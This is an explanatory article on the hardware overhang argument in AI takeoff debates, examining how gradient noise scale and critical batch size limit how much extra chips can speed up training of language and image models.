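# Does data-parallel hardware shorten the gap between human-level and superhuman AI? Batch-size limits and the hardware overhang argument

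## What is a hardware overhang, and where does training speed come in?

A hardware overhang exists when the world already has far more computer chips than the first AI system of a given ability needs to run. The idea is part of the debate about takeoff speed, or how quickly AI would go from about human level to far beyond it. If the world has a thousand times more chips than the first human-level system uses, people could put the rest to work without waiting for new factories, and a large jump in capability could come soon after that system appears.

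The size of the jump depends on what the extra chips can do. They could run more copies of the system or train a better one. Training is a sequence of steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. Extra chips let each step use more data, but past a certain point, more data per step barely reduces the number of steps. So a very large stock of chips may shorten training by much less than its size suggests.

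### Where the idea came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, presented the core of the hardware overhang argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that computing hardware was far ahead of AI theory, so getting the theory right could produce a sudden jump in AI capability.

Two years later, Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) responded to a forecast by several AI researchers that chips with the processing power of a brain will soon be cheap, that cheap chips will lead to the right software within about two decades, and that human-level AI will therefore arrive before 2060. Sandberg explained the response in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will run near the limit of what its makers can afford, few spare chips will exist, and later growth will have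 to wait for more hardware. If software holds it back, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight, and by the time they find it, the available hardware will far exceed what one system needs. The hardware's owners could immediately run many copies of the system, or faster or larger versions. Sandberg concluded that early human-level AI should bring a gradual takeoff and late human-level AI a sharp one.

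Others soon estimated the size of the overhang. According to *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than human-level intelligence requires. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) described AIs that spread across the hardware base until they outnumber people and that might think thousands or millions of times faster than people do.

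The best-known statement of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom thought that buying more computing power for a system, once it had been shown to work, might easily add several orders of magnitude, and that customised chips might add one or two more. He added that the scope for expansion depends on how much hardware the system uses at the start, which matters a good deal today. A million dollars could scale up a program that runs on a PC by a factor of thousands, but a program that already fills a supercomputer costs far more to scale. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) similarly describes the opposite of an overhang as a world where the software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful systems are expensive and therefore rare.

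The meaning has since changed. *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023) reports that researchers were using several incompatible definitions, and proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) likewise uses the word for how fast leading labs could raise capabilities if they wanted to and had permission, especially by using more computation in training. Earlier writers were thinking mostly about chips that run AI, whereas the newer usage is about chips that train it and assumes that a training run can use a sudden influx of chips. The older definition, a stock of chips, has the advantage of not specifying how the chips are used.

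### How training works

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for good values of these parameters. A language model trains mostly on text, split into tokens about the length of a short word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures the model's error, and it is lower when the model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Calculus then gives the gradient, a list showing how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Each training step adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step repeats the calculation with the new values.

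The gradient from a single passage is a noisy estimate of how to change the weights to improve the model, so each training step averages the gradient over many passages. The amount of data in that average is the batch size.

Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A hypothetical run might train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text, in batches of 10 million tokens.

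- Total work: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Number of steps: 10¹³ ÷ 10⁷ = 1 million.
- Duration, at five seconds a step: 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

About 3,000 chips would keep up that pace if each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

These chips are accelerators, mostly graphics processors and similar specialised chips. An accelerator is fast because it contains thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers at the same time. This suits neural networks, because most of the work in a step is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry of the result can be computed independently. If every operation in a calculation needs the previous result, the operations have to run one after another, and adding more arithmetic units or more chips doesn't speed them up.

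Training involves both parallel and serial work. Within a step, hardware can process millions of tokens in parallel. But each token must go through the network's layers in order, and each step cannot begin until the previous one has updated the parameters.

The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a copy of the model and computes the gradient for its own part of the batch, and the chips combine their results before taking the step. In the invented run, if both the chips and the batch are doubled, each step still takes five seconds but processes twice as much data. If the model then needs half as many steps, training takes 29 days. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei reported in OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018) that at small batch sizes, a developer can run twice as many chips for half as long without using more computation.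 At very large batch sizes, they found that more parallelisation no longer made training faster, roughly because the added data had become redundant.

Model parallelism splits the model itself across chips. Engineers can put successive layers on different chips, which makes room for models too big for one chip, although each token still has to pass through every layer in turn. They can also divide the multiplications inside a layer among several chips, which shortens each training step until the time spent exchanging partial results cancels the gain. Some models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token, so different chips can hold different experts. All these methods can be combined with data parallelism, and OpenAI expected in 2018 that model parallelism might allow further parallelisation on top of it. Model parallelism can change how long a training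 step takes, but each step still has to finish before the next can start.

### Measuring the gap

A human-level system does most intellectual work about as well as a competent professional. A superhuman system does the same range of work far better than the best human experts. Neither term has a sharp boundary. Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It knows much less than an adult but thinks much faster, so it is perhaps roughly human-level on balance. Real systems also have uneven abilities, so it is better to think of "human level" as a range.

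One can measure the gap between human-level and superhuman AI in calendar time or in computation. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives his categories for calendar time: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The gap in computation is how many times more FLOP it takes to train the superhuman system than the human-level one. Nobody knows that number, but ten and a hundred are convenient values to reason with.

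The two measures are linked by a division:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second that each chip delivers)

A hardware overhang increases the number of chips available without changing the computation a training run needs. Suppose the superhuman model needs a hundred times the FLOP of the invented run, but its developer suddenly has 300,000 chips instead of 3,000. The formula again gives 58 days, so a hundredfold gap in computation takes only about two months to close. But the formula assumes that all 300,000 chips are equally useful on a single training run. If the batch cannot usefully grow any further, the average output per chip falls as chips are added, and training could take much longer than 58 days even if the FLOP and chip estimates are right.

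### What spare chips can do

Once a human-level system exists, its owners could use spare chips in four ways, which differ greatly in how easily the work can be split across chips.

**Running more copies.** This is the easiest, since copies don't have to wait for one another. Modern training also creates its own overhang. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that when a training run ends, the chips it used can run large numbers of fast-thinking AIs. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the 3,000 chips in the invented run could in principle generate 6 million tokens per second, enough for 600,000 copies writing at ten tokens a second, around three times the pace of speech. Real systems would manage fewer, because generating text uses chips less efficiently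 than training does. Even a tenth of that number would be a very large workforce, and the batch limit doesn't restrict how many copies can run.

Bostrom wrote that faster computers would make each copy of an AI run faster, and that more processors would too, to the degree that the program can be parallelised. A language model can be only partly parallelised, because it writes one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. Spreading the model over more chips cuts the time per token up to a point, after which communication between the chips limits the speed. The speed-ups of thousands or millions that Muehlhauser and Bostrom had in mind would therefore be hard to reach just by adding chips of the same kind. Yudkowsky suspected that a midsize computer cluster could do high-grade thinking at a serial speed far above a human's, even with less total parallel power than a brain.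 That would depend on fast individual processors, so a large stock of ordinary ones doesn't show whether he was right.

**Training a better model.** The batch limit directly affects only this use of extra hardware, which early writers described least. Sandberg's summary mentions "big versions" of an AI alongside copies, as though a bigger version could simply be switched on. Bostrom thought extra hardware would readily increase the number and speed of minds, but he called the case for raising their quality "less straightforward". With neural networks, this is because a larger model has to be trained before anyone can run it, and training takes time. A partial exception is that an existing model, with its parameters unchanged, often does better on hard problems when it gets more computation while answering. It can reason for longer, which is serial work, or make many attempts and keep the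 best, which amounts to running more copies.

Much of AI research consists of modest-sized training runs that test an idea, and a lab with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times as many of them side by side. These trials might lead to better software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers improvements in network architecture, training methods and data that would make AI far more capable on existing hardware. The batch-size limit affects this research only through the time each trial takes to finish. That could still matter where one experiment has to end before anyone can design the next. Sandberg made the same point about people, arguing that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten.

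### The same model sooner, or a bigger model in the same time?

OpenAI valued faster training because it "makes more powerful models possible" and speeds up research. An overhang may not provide both benefits equally.

A developer who wants to train the same model sooner still has the same total amount of work to do. Extra chips can help only by allowing a larger batch, so that the run needs fewer steps, or by splitting the model more finely, so that each step takes less time. Both have limits, and once the developer reaches them, adding more chips doesn't shorten training.

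A developer can also use extra chips to train a bigger model in the same time. A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the arithmetic in every step, and model parallelism can spread at least part of that arithmetic over more hardware. In the invented run, if the arithmetic could be spread perfectly, 30,000 chips would train a model of 1 trillion parameters on the same 10 trillion tokens, in the same million steps and 58 days.

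However, the bigger model would be short of data. Compute-optimal training uses the combination of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, which requires the two to grow roughly in proportion. A model with ten times the parameters would then need ten times the tokens, and training it would take a hundred times the FLOP. With the batch still at 10 million tokens, the run would need 10 million steps and last about 580 days, even if every step still took only five seconds. To finish in 58 days, the developer would have to raise the batch to 100 million tokens without making each token less useful.

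## Why does adding chips eventually stop speeding up training?

A larger batch only makes each training step's estimate of the gradient more accurate, and once that estimate is nearly exact, extra data barely improves it. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) gives a formula for the point where the returns fade. Around the same time, a team at Google measured that point directly by training more than 160,000 models. Researchers have since amended both studies but still start from them.

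### From a noisy gradient to a limit

The model's parameters are θ, and L(θ) is the loss over all the data the model might train on. The true gradient G is the gradient of that loss. Computing G at every step would take too much computation, so each step instead uses the average gradient over a batch of B random examples. This estimate equals G on average, but the estimate from any single batch differs from G by a random amount.

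The error in the batch average depends on how much the gradient varies from example to example. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients, which records how much each component varies across examples and how the components vary together. The covariance of the batch average is then Σ/B. Similarly, quadrupling the sample in an opinion poll cuts the variance to a quarter, which only halves the typical error.

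To find out how much a step lowers the loss, McCandlish and colleagues approximated the loss near the current parameters by a slope and a curvature. Suppose first that the exact gradient is available and the step moves the parameters by −εG, where ε is the learning rate, the number that sets the length of the step. Then

L(θ − εG) ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² GᵀHG

Here |G|² is the squared length of the gradient, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes from place to place. The middle term is the reduction in loss from going downhill. The last term offsets that reduction as the step gets longer, because the slope flattens out and eventually the loss rises again. The learning rate that best balances the two is εmax = |G|²/GᵀHG, which lowers the loss by ΔLmax = |G|⁴/(2GᵀHG).

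A real step has to use the noisy estimate. On average the noise leaves the gain unchanged, because errors in opposite directions cancel. They don't cancel in the cost term, since a random push across a valley leads uphill whichever side it goes. The expected loss after a noisy step is

L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and tr(HΣ) amounts to the total noise with each direction weighted by its curvature. Minimising this expression over ε gives the central result:

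- best learning rate = εmax / (1 + N/B)
- progress per step = ΔLmax / (1 + N/B)
- N = tr(HΣ) / GᵀHG

N is the gradient noise scale. When the batch size B is much smaller than N, progress per step is almost proportional to B, so doubling the batch roughly halves the number of steps needed. At B = N, a step makes half the maximum progress, ΔLmax, which an exact gradient would achieve. When B is much larger than N, progress per step is already close to ΔLmax, so doubling the batch wastes nearly all the added computation.

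A larger batch helps mainly because it makes a higher learning rate safe. In this model, if a developer enlarges the batch but keeps the learning rate that was best for the old one, each step can make at most twice as much progress as before, however large the new batch is.

### A small example

Computing the Hessian of a large network is expensive, so in practice researchers mostly use a simplified version. If the curvature is the same in every direction, H cancels out and the noise scale becomes

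simple noise scale = tr(Σ) / |G|²

This is the total variance of the gradient across examples divided by the gradient's squared length.

Suppose a model has two parameters and a true gradient of (3, 4), whose squared length is 9 + 16 = 25. Across individual examples, the first component of the gradient has a standard deviation of 30 and the second has a standard deviation of 40. The variances, 900 and 1,600, add up to 2,500, so the simple noise scale is 2,500/25 = 100 examples.

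A gradient from one example is almost useless here, because the noise in each component is ten times the signal. Averaging 100 examples reduces the standard deviations to 3 and 4, the same size as the gradient's components. With 10,000 examples they are 0.3 and 0.4, so a second independent batch would give almost the same gradient and be largely redundant.

Data-parallel training lets engineers measure this quantity with little extra computation. Suppose ten chips each process ten of the 100 examples. The squared length of each chip's own gradient averages 25 + 2,500/10 = 275, because noise adds to the squared length. After the chips combine their results, the squared length averages 25 + 2,500/100 = 50. An engineer who observes 275 and 50 can solve the two equations for the signal of 25 and the variance of 2,500. Real measurements fluctuate, so McCandlish and colleagues averaged them over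 many steps.

### Trading data for time

The same formula gives the cost of a whole training run. Suppose a run with exact gradients would need Smin steps. With a batch of B, each unit of that progress takes 1 + N/B steps, so the run needs S = Smin(1 + N/B) steps in total. It processes B examples per step, or E = Smin(N + B) examples altogether. With a very small batch, E approaches its own minimum, Emin = N × Smin. Dividing each quantity by its minimum gives

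S/Smin − 1 = N/B and E/Emin − 1 = B/N

and multiplying the two gives the trade-off curve:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

If the noise scale changes during training, its average over the run takes the place of N. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as Emin/Smin, which in this theory equals the averaged noise scale. For the two-parameter example, holding the noise scale at 100, the curve looks like this:

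| Batch size | Progress per step, share of maximum | Steps, multiple of minimum | Examples, multiple of minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 101 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9% | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.1 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.01 | 101 |

At the critical batch size, both brackets equal 1, so training takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data.

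In an ideal cluster, where the number of chips grows with the batch size and communication takes no time, the number of steps determines how long a run lasts and the number of examples determines how much computation it uses. Increasing the batch size from 1 to 10 makes the run about a ninth as long and uses about 9% more computation. Increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 makes the run only about 8% shorter and uses about nine times the computation. For a run already at the critical batch size, larger batches can at most double the speed, even with unlimited chips.

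### Why an exact gradient still needs many steps

The trade-off curve includes a minimum number of training steps, Smin, but doesn't explain why there is one. Even with an exact gradient, the model can't reach the answer in one step, because the gradient gives only the slope at the current point and one learning rate has to suit directions of very different steepness.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, illustrated this with a loss simple enough to solve exactly, a bowl that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Take a direction with curvature h and gradient variance c. After t steps at learning rate ε, the expected loss in that direction is the starting loss multiplied by (1 − εh)²ᵗ, plus a contribution from noise that climbs towards a floor of

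εc / (2B(2 − εh))

Batch size affects only the loss floor. A larger batch lowers it, so the developer can raise the learning rate without ending up at a worse loss. But the learning rate can't exceed 2/h, where h is the curvature in the steepest direction. Above that limit, each update overshoots by more than the last and training diverges.

Suppose the steepest direction has a curvature of 1 and the flattest a curvature of 1/1,000. A learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum along the steepest direction in one step. Along the flattest, it removes only 0.1% of the remaining distance per step, so halving that distance takes about 690 steps. This calculation already assumes no noise, so more data could not reduce the number of steps.

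Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found the corresponding pattern in an image classifier. Its best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size while noise was the main obstacle, then stayed constant once curvature became the main obstacle. The switch was often very sharp, whereas the 2018 formula predicts a gradual bend. *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026) also attributes diminishing returns to the curvature of the loss, which limits how far a step can safely go.

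If this explanation is right, changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, might raise the limit. Some optimisers partly correct for uneven curvature, and Zhang and colleagues found much larger critical batch sizes with two of them.

### Testing the formula

The derivation covers a single step at one point in training, and McCandlish and colleagues called several of its assumptions unfounded. Its value depended on whether its predictions matched complete training runs.

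"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" tests whether the simple noise scale predicts the critical batch size for image classifiers, image generators, a language model and agents that play video games. For each task, the researchers trained with many batch sizes and searched for the best constant learning rate for each. They then fixed a series of performance targets, such as eight training error rates between 20% and 0.4% for a classifier of house numbers photographed from the street. At each batch size, they recorded the steps and examples used by the run that reached each target fastest, then fitted the trade-off curve to the results to obtain the critical batch size. They measured the simple noise scale separately, in one well-tuned run per task, so the prediction took far less compute than measuring the critical batch size itself.

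The trade-off curve fitted most tasks remarkably well. The noise scale was a rougher guide. These are the averages over training for the tasks other than games, with the ratio added:

| Task | Critical batch size | Simple noise scale | Noise scale ÷ critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 200 images | 900 | 4.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 500 images | 4,000 | 8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 900 images | 2,000 | 2.2 |
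| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 15,000 images | 30,000 | 2 |
| Reproducing house numbers (autoencoder) | 40 images | 2 | 0.05 |
| Generating house numbers (variational autoencoder) | 200 images | 10 | 0.05 |
| Predicting text (Billion Word) | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 | 1.5 |

With the games included, the critical batch size ranged from tens of images to millions of game frames, so a prediction that is usually right to within a factor of ten is informative. McCandlish and colleagues say the ratio between the noise scale and the critical batch size varies by about an order of magnitude across tasks, but the table shows a larger spread. The noise scale was eight times too high for the house-number classifier and twenty times too low for the two generative networks. They had no explanation for the differences. For the house-number classifier, they also measured the full noise scale, which includes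 the Hessian. It predicted the critical batch size better, so uneven curvature probably accounts for part of the gap.

The limit also rose during training. For the text model, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens early in the run, compared with an average of 100,000. For ImageNet, it was 1,000 images early on, compared with an average of 15,000. Based on the formula, this is probably because the gradient shrinks as the model approaches a minimum of the loss, while the disagreement between examples stays roughly the same, so the ratio of disagreement to gradient grows. OpenAI's more intuitive explanation was that an image classifier first learns edges and textures, which a few images are enough to show. Later it learns about whole objects, and a batch can then include many more images before they become repetitive.

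Model size had no clear effect on the noise scale except through the loss. McCandlish and colleagues compared three sizes of an LSTM, an older kind of language network, and found roughly the same noise scale whenever the models had the same loss. The larger networks ended with higher noise scales only because they reached lower losses.

### Where the derivation is weakest

The derivation uses the step that lowers the loss most right now, which is often a bad way to reach a low loss eventually. McCandlish and colleagues tried this by following a nearly exact gradient and searching for the best step length every time. After a few good steps, progress almost stopped. In ordinary training, they found that the average step was about twice as long as the one that would have lowered the loss most immediately, and the parameters swung back and forth in steep directions. So the formula doesn't correctly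 describe how much progress each step makes, but it did much better at predicting how fast one batch size trains relative to another, which is what matters for adding chips.

Uneven curvature causes a separate problem for the simple noise scale. If the variances in the two-parameter example are swapped, so that the first component has 1,600 and the second 900, the simple noise scale is still 100. But the full noise scale is about 176 if the first direction is a hundred times more sharply curved than the second, and about 57 if the reverse is true. A network with billions of parameters has far more room for such differences.

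The theory also assumes a well-chosen learning rate at every batch size. In one experiment, McCandlish and colleagues briefly cut the ratio of learning rate to batch size by a factor of 16, and the measured noise scale rose by the same factor until they restored the original settings. Measurements from a poorly tuned run can therefore greatly overstate how far training can be parallelized. *Two Clocks* (2026) adds that the critical batch size is independent of the learning rate only if the developer retunes the rate for each batch size. If the developer instead sets the rate by a fixed rule, as is common, the critical batch size depends on the starting rate.

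Finally, the derivation covers only the loss on training data, so a model trained with large batches could still do worse on examples it has never seen. Other researchers had already reported such a decline, and the Google study examined it closely.

### Measuring the limit directly

In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) counted the steps a model needed to first reach a chosen error on data held out from training, rather than relying on a formula. They repeated the count at many batch sizes for 35 workloads, each a combination of a model, a training algorithm and a data set, and trained 168,160 models in total. The workloads covered six families of network, three algorithms and seven data sets, the smallest with 45,000 images and the largest with about 26 billion sentences.

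Shallue and colleagues needed so many trials because they ran a new search for the best settings at every batch size. Researchers had often found a good learning rate at one batch size and then used a rule of thumb for the rest, such as doubling the rate whenever the batch doubled, which favours batch sizes close to the one they tuned. Each new search usually included 100 successful trials, and Shallue and colleagues repeated it if the best setting lay at the edge of the range. They found that neither of the two popular scaling rules held consistently, and that the best learning rate sometimes even fell as the batch grew.

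Every workload followed the same pattern. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of training steps ("perfect scaling"). Further increases then saved fewer and fewer steps, until the workload reached "maximal data parallelism", where larger batches saved none. The trade-off curve has much the same shape, except that in theory a larger batch always saves some steps. At ten times the critical batch size, a run is already within 10% of the minimum number of steps, and experimental noise can easily hide a difference that small.

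Perfect scaling ended at a batch of 16 examples for some workloads and 8,192 for others, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to about 65,000. For example, Shallue and Dahl (2019) report in *Measuring the Limits of Data Parallel Training for Neural Networks* that a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs gained nothing from batches larger than 1,024, while a larger one trained on ImageNet was still gaining at 65,536.

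No single property explained the variation. On the same news text, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, could use much larger batches than an LSTM. But narrower transformers could use larger batches than wider ones, so a bigger model did not always have a higher limit. More data did not always raise the limit either. A web text collection nearly a thousand times larger than the news text supported slightly smaller batches.

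The optimiser made a clearer difference. For the small CIFAR-10 classifier, perfect scaling ended at a batch size of 16 with plain gradient descent and at 256 with momentum, a method that carries part of each update into the next. OpenAI suggested that the noise scale explained a major part of the variation Google found. That may be right for differences between tasks, but the formula for the noise scale has no term for the optimiser, so it doesn't directly explain a sixteenfold change on the same model and data.

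### Do large batches produce worse models?

Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches necessarily harm performance on unseen data. They argued that much of the earlier disagreement came from poor tuning and from how researchers set the training budget for each batch size. Giving every batch size the same number of passes through the data tends to favor small batches, which take more steps, while giving each the same number of steps tends to favor large batches, which see more data.

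However, on ImageNet, the researchers couldn't reach their target error with batches above 16,384 until they added label smoothing, which discourages a model from being too certain of its answers. This reduced overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. Gradient noise seems to provide some of the same protection, and large batches reduce that noise.

Smith and colleagues later found a case where the protection mattered even with careful tuning. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps at various batch sizes, choosing the best learning rate for each. Test accuracy was 94.9% with a batch of 2,048 and 92.5% with a batch of 16,384. More generally, they found that very large batches could do worse on test data even while reaching a lower training loss, so the worse results weren't simply due to too little training.

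This corrects the 2018 finding for at least some image models, but it may matter less for language models. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 9,725 steps with the larger batch amount to roughly 3,200 passes through the data. A language model that reads most of its text once or a few times has much less opportunity to overfit. If language models did have this problem, the limit on useful chips would be even lower, because developers would have to keep some noise in the gradient to preserve quality.

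### What later work kept and corrected

Both papers measured the value of a larger batch by the number of training steps it saves, and both found that the savings eventually run out. Later researchers have generally accepted this, but they have been much less satisfied with the simple noise scale as a predictor of where the savings end.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) objected in particular to the assumptions that developers use plain gradient descent and that curvature is even. Developers usually train language models with an optimiser called Adam instead. On two language models, they found that the noise scale was several orders of magnitude below the limit they measured directly. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) accordingly treats the noise scale as a "useful intuition for the turnover, not an exact critical-batch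 estimator".

The broadest recent test was more favorable to the noise scale. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded the noise scale in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators with up to 1 billion parameters. In all three, it followed the general trend of the critical batch size, but it tended to be too high for classifiers and too low for the generative models, as in most of the 2018 table. They suspect that uneven curvature is one cause of these errors, particularly in text, where some tokens are far more common than others. They also confirmed that modern networks of different sizes have similar noise scales at the same loss.

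Part of the disagreement concerns definitions. The 2018 definition puts the critical batch size at 50% efficiency, where the run uses twice the minimum data. Aach and colleagues mainly used a stricter definition from later work, which allows only 20% extra data. On the trade-off curve, 20% extra data corresponds to a batch one fifth as large, so two papers with identical observations can report limits that differ fivefold. With the 50% definition, the error for image classifiers in *OpenGNS* largely disappeared. Merrill and colleagues used a third criterion, the largest batch from which the loss recovers after a short stretch of further training. Aach and colleagues think this is closer to the largest batch that doesn't break training, which would explain some of the gap between the two results.

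More recent evidence also conflicts with the trade-off curve. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, studied a now common schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only at the end. The 2018 curve implies that a smaller batch always needs less data to reach a given loss. During the constant phase, they found that this held only down to a certain loss, below which runs with larger batches needed less data.

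The noise floor described by Zhang and colleagues is a plausible explanation for the reversal. Zhou and colleagues used one learning rate for all their batches, from 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At a fixed rate, a smaller batch has a higher floor and will stall above a low enough target, no matter how much data it processes. McCandlish and colleagues had instead picked the best learning rate for each batch size. The new result therefore shows that their curve doesn't fit a common way of training, but it doesn't show that the curve fails when the learning rate is tuned for each batch size. The replacement formula proposed by Zhou and colleagues still contains a minimum number of steps, and the data needed to reach the target rises without limit as a run approaches that minimum.

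## How large a batch can language models use, and does the limit rise as they improve?

If the critical batch size rises fast enough as models improve, it might never limit a developer with many chips. OpenAI predicted in 2018 that it would rise, for two reasons. First, harder tasks seemed to tolerate larger batches. The best batch size for the five-a-side version of Dota 2, a complex strategy game, was more than 10,000 times the best one for Pong. Second, early evidence suggested that more powerful models had a higher gradient noise scale on the same task, though only because they reached a lower loss.

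OpenAI connected this to the speed of AI progress. The computation used in the largest training runs was then doubling every 3.5 months, and that growth depended on how much developers would spend and whether their algorithms could use so many chips at once. If the usable batch size kept rising, the algorithms would not limit that growth, and OpenAI thought this highlighted "the possibility of rapid increases in AI capabilities over the next few years". For the overhang argument, a rising batch size would mean that the models nearest to human level are also the ones best able to use a sudden supply of chips.

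Language models are a good test of the claim about stronger models but a poor test of the claim about harder tasks, because their main training task, predicting the next token, has stayed the same.

### Is it the loss or the data?

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues turned the forecast into a formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They estimated the critical batch size for fairly small models and fitted it as a power of the loss, so a given percentage fall in the loss always raises the limit by the same factor. If this formula is right, anything that lowers the loss raises the limit, including training a bigger model on the same text.

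That is hard to check from ordinary training runs, because developers usually increase model size and data together. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) varied them separately in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (This is Hanlin Zhang, not the Guodong Zhang of the 2019 work on optimisers.) They trained language models of five sizes, from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, on C4, a collection of web text. Their batches ranged from 64 to 16,384 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens.

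For each model size, their target was the loss that a batch of 256 sequences reached after about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the compute-optimal amount. They then counted the steps that every other batch size needed to reach that loss. They used the stricter definition of the critical batch size, which allows only 20% extra data.

Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so they have to know in advance how long the run will be. The researchers couldn't know this, because the length of the run was what they were measuring. They instead kept the learning rate constant and tested a running average of the model's recent parameters, which smooths out the noise in a similar way. In their comparisons, this did about as well as the usual schedules.

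The experiment gave three results:

- **Model and data together.** From the smallest model, with 1.7 billion tokens, to the largest, with 25 billion, the critical batch size rose from about 380,000 to 1.3 million tokens.
- **Model size alone.** With the data held at 3.07 billion tokens, the limit hardly moved. It grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.087, which comes to about 26% over the whole range of sizes.
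- **Data alone.** With the model held at 302 million parameters and the data varied from about a quarter to four times the compute-optimal amount, the limit rose about as much as when both grew. It followed D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens.

This is evidence against the 2020 formula. A larger model reaches a lower loss on the same data, so the formula predicts a noticeably higher limit for it. Models of different sizes do have similar noise scales at the same loss, but the noise scale only roughly predicts the critical batch size, which Zhang and colleagues measured directly.

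They also gave a theoretical reason why the limit should depend on the amount of data. In linear regression, which is simple enough to analyse exactly, the final error depends on the learning rate and the batch size only through the ratio of the first to the second. A run with more data has more time to cover the distance to the answer, so it does best with a lower ratio, which suppresses more noise. The largest batch that achieves the best ratio is the one paired with the highest safe learning rate, so it grows as the best ratio falls. The same analysis predicts no growth if most of the error comes from the remaining distance rather than from noise. Making a very wide network even wider can't change the limit much, because very wide networks with suitable starting values all train in nearly the same way.

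In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Cerebras got almost the same exponent, 0.462, by a different method. They trained hundreds of models on a different collection of text, with the usual falling learning rate. For each batch size, they fitted a curve of final loss against training data and used it to estimate how much data a given loss would require. They then fitted the 2018 trade-off curve to those estimates and calculated the critical batch size using the 2018 definition.

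They also saw why the loss had looked like the right variable. A power of the loss fitted the results well among models of one size, or models with the same number of tokens per parameter. Across all their models, a power of the amount of data fitted well but a power of the loss didn't. The exponent for data is less certain than the close match suggests. It rose to about 0.5 when they included their larger runs in the fit, partly because the limit for their smallest model, with 111 million parameters, fell below the trend when they trained it on far more data than is compute-optimal.

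OpenAI was right that the limit would rise, but the rise comes mostly from more data. According to fits by Zhang and colleagues, ten times the data roughly triples the critical batch size, while ten times the parameters on the same data raises it by about 22%. A developer who uses spare chips to train a much bigger model without finding more text may well get a better model, but its batch limit will be nearly the same.

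### Does the limit keep rising during training?

These laws give one number for a whole run. Merrill and colleagues measured how the limit changes within a run, using OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, two language models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. They resumed training several times from each of various intermediate versions, using a different batch size each time. They scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, a common rule for Adam, and compared the losses after 2 billion more tokens. They defined the critical batch size as the largest batch size whose loss was no more than 0.01 above that of any smaller batch.

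The limit started near zero, rose steeply and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The paper places the steep rise in the first "50k tokens", which is less than a single batch and presumably an error. The limit followed a similar curve in both models, which fits the finding that model size has little effect on it.

A plateau is hard to reconcile with a power law. If the limit stops rising partway through a run, the average over a longer run gets closer to the plateau but never exceeds it, whereas D^0.47 grows without end. Merrill and colleagues write that they don't know whether their curve could produce the square-root growth that others found. The two don't clearly conflict at the scale they studied, because the power law doesn't reach a batch size of 17 million tokens until a run of about 5 trillion tokens, and their training budget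 was 600 billion.

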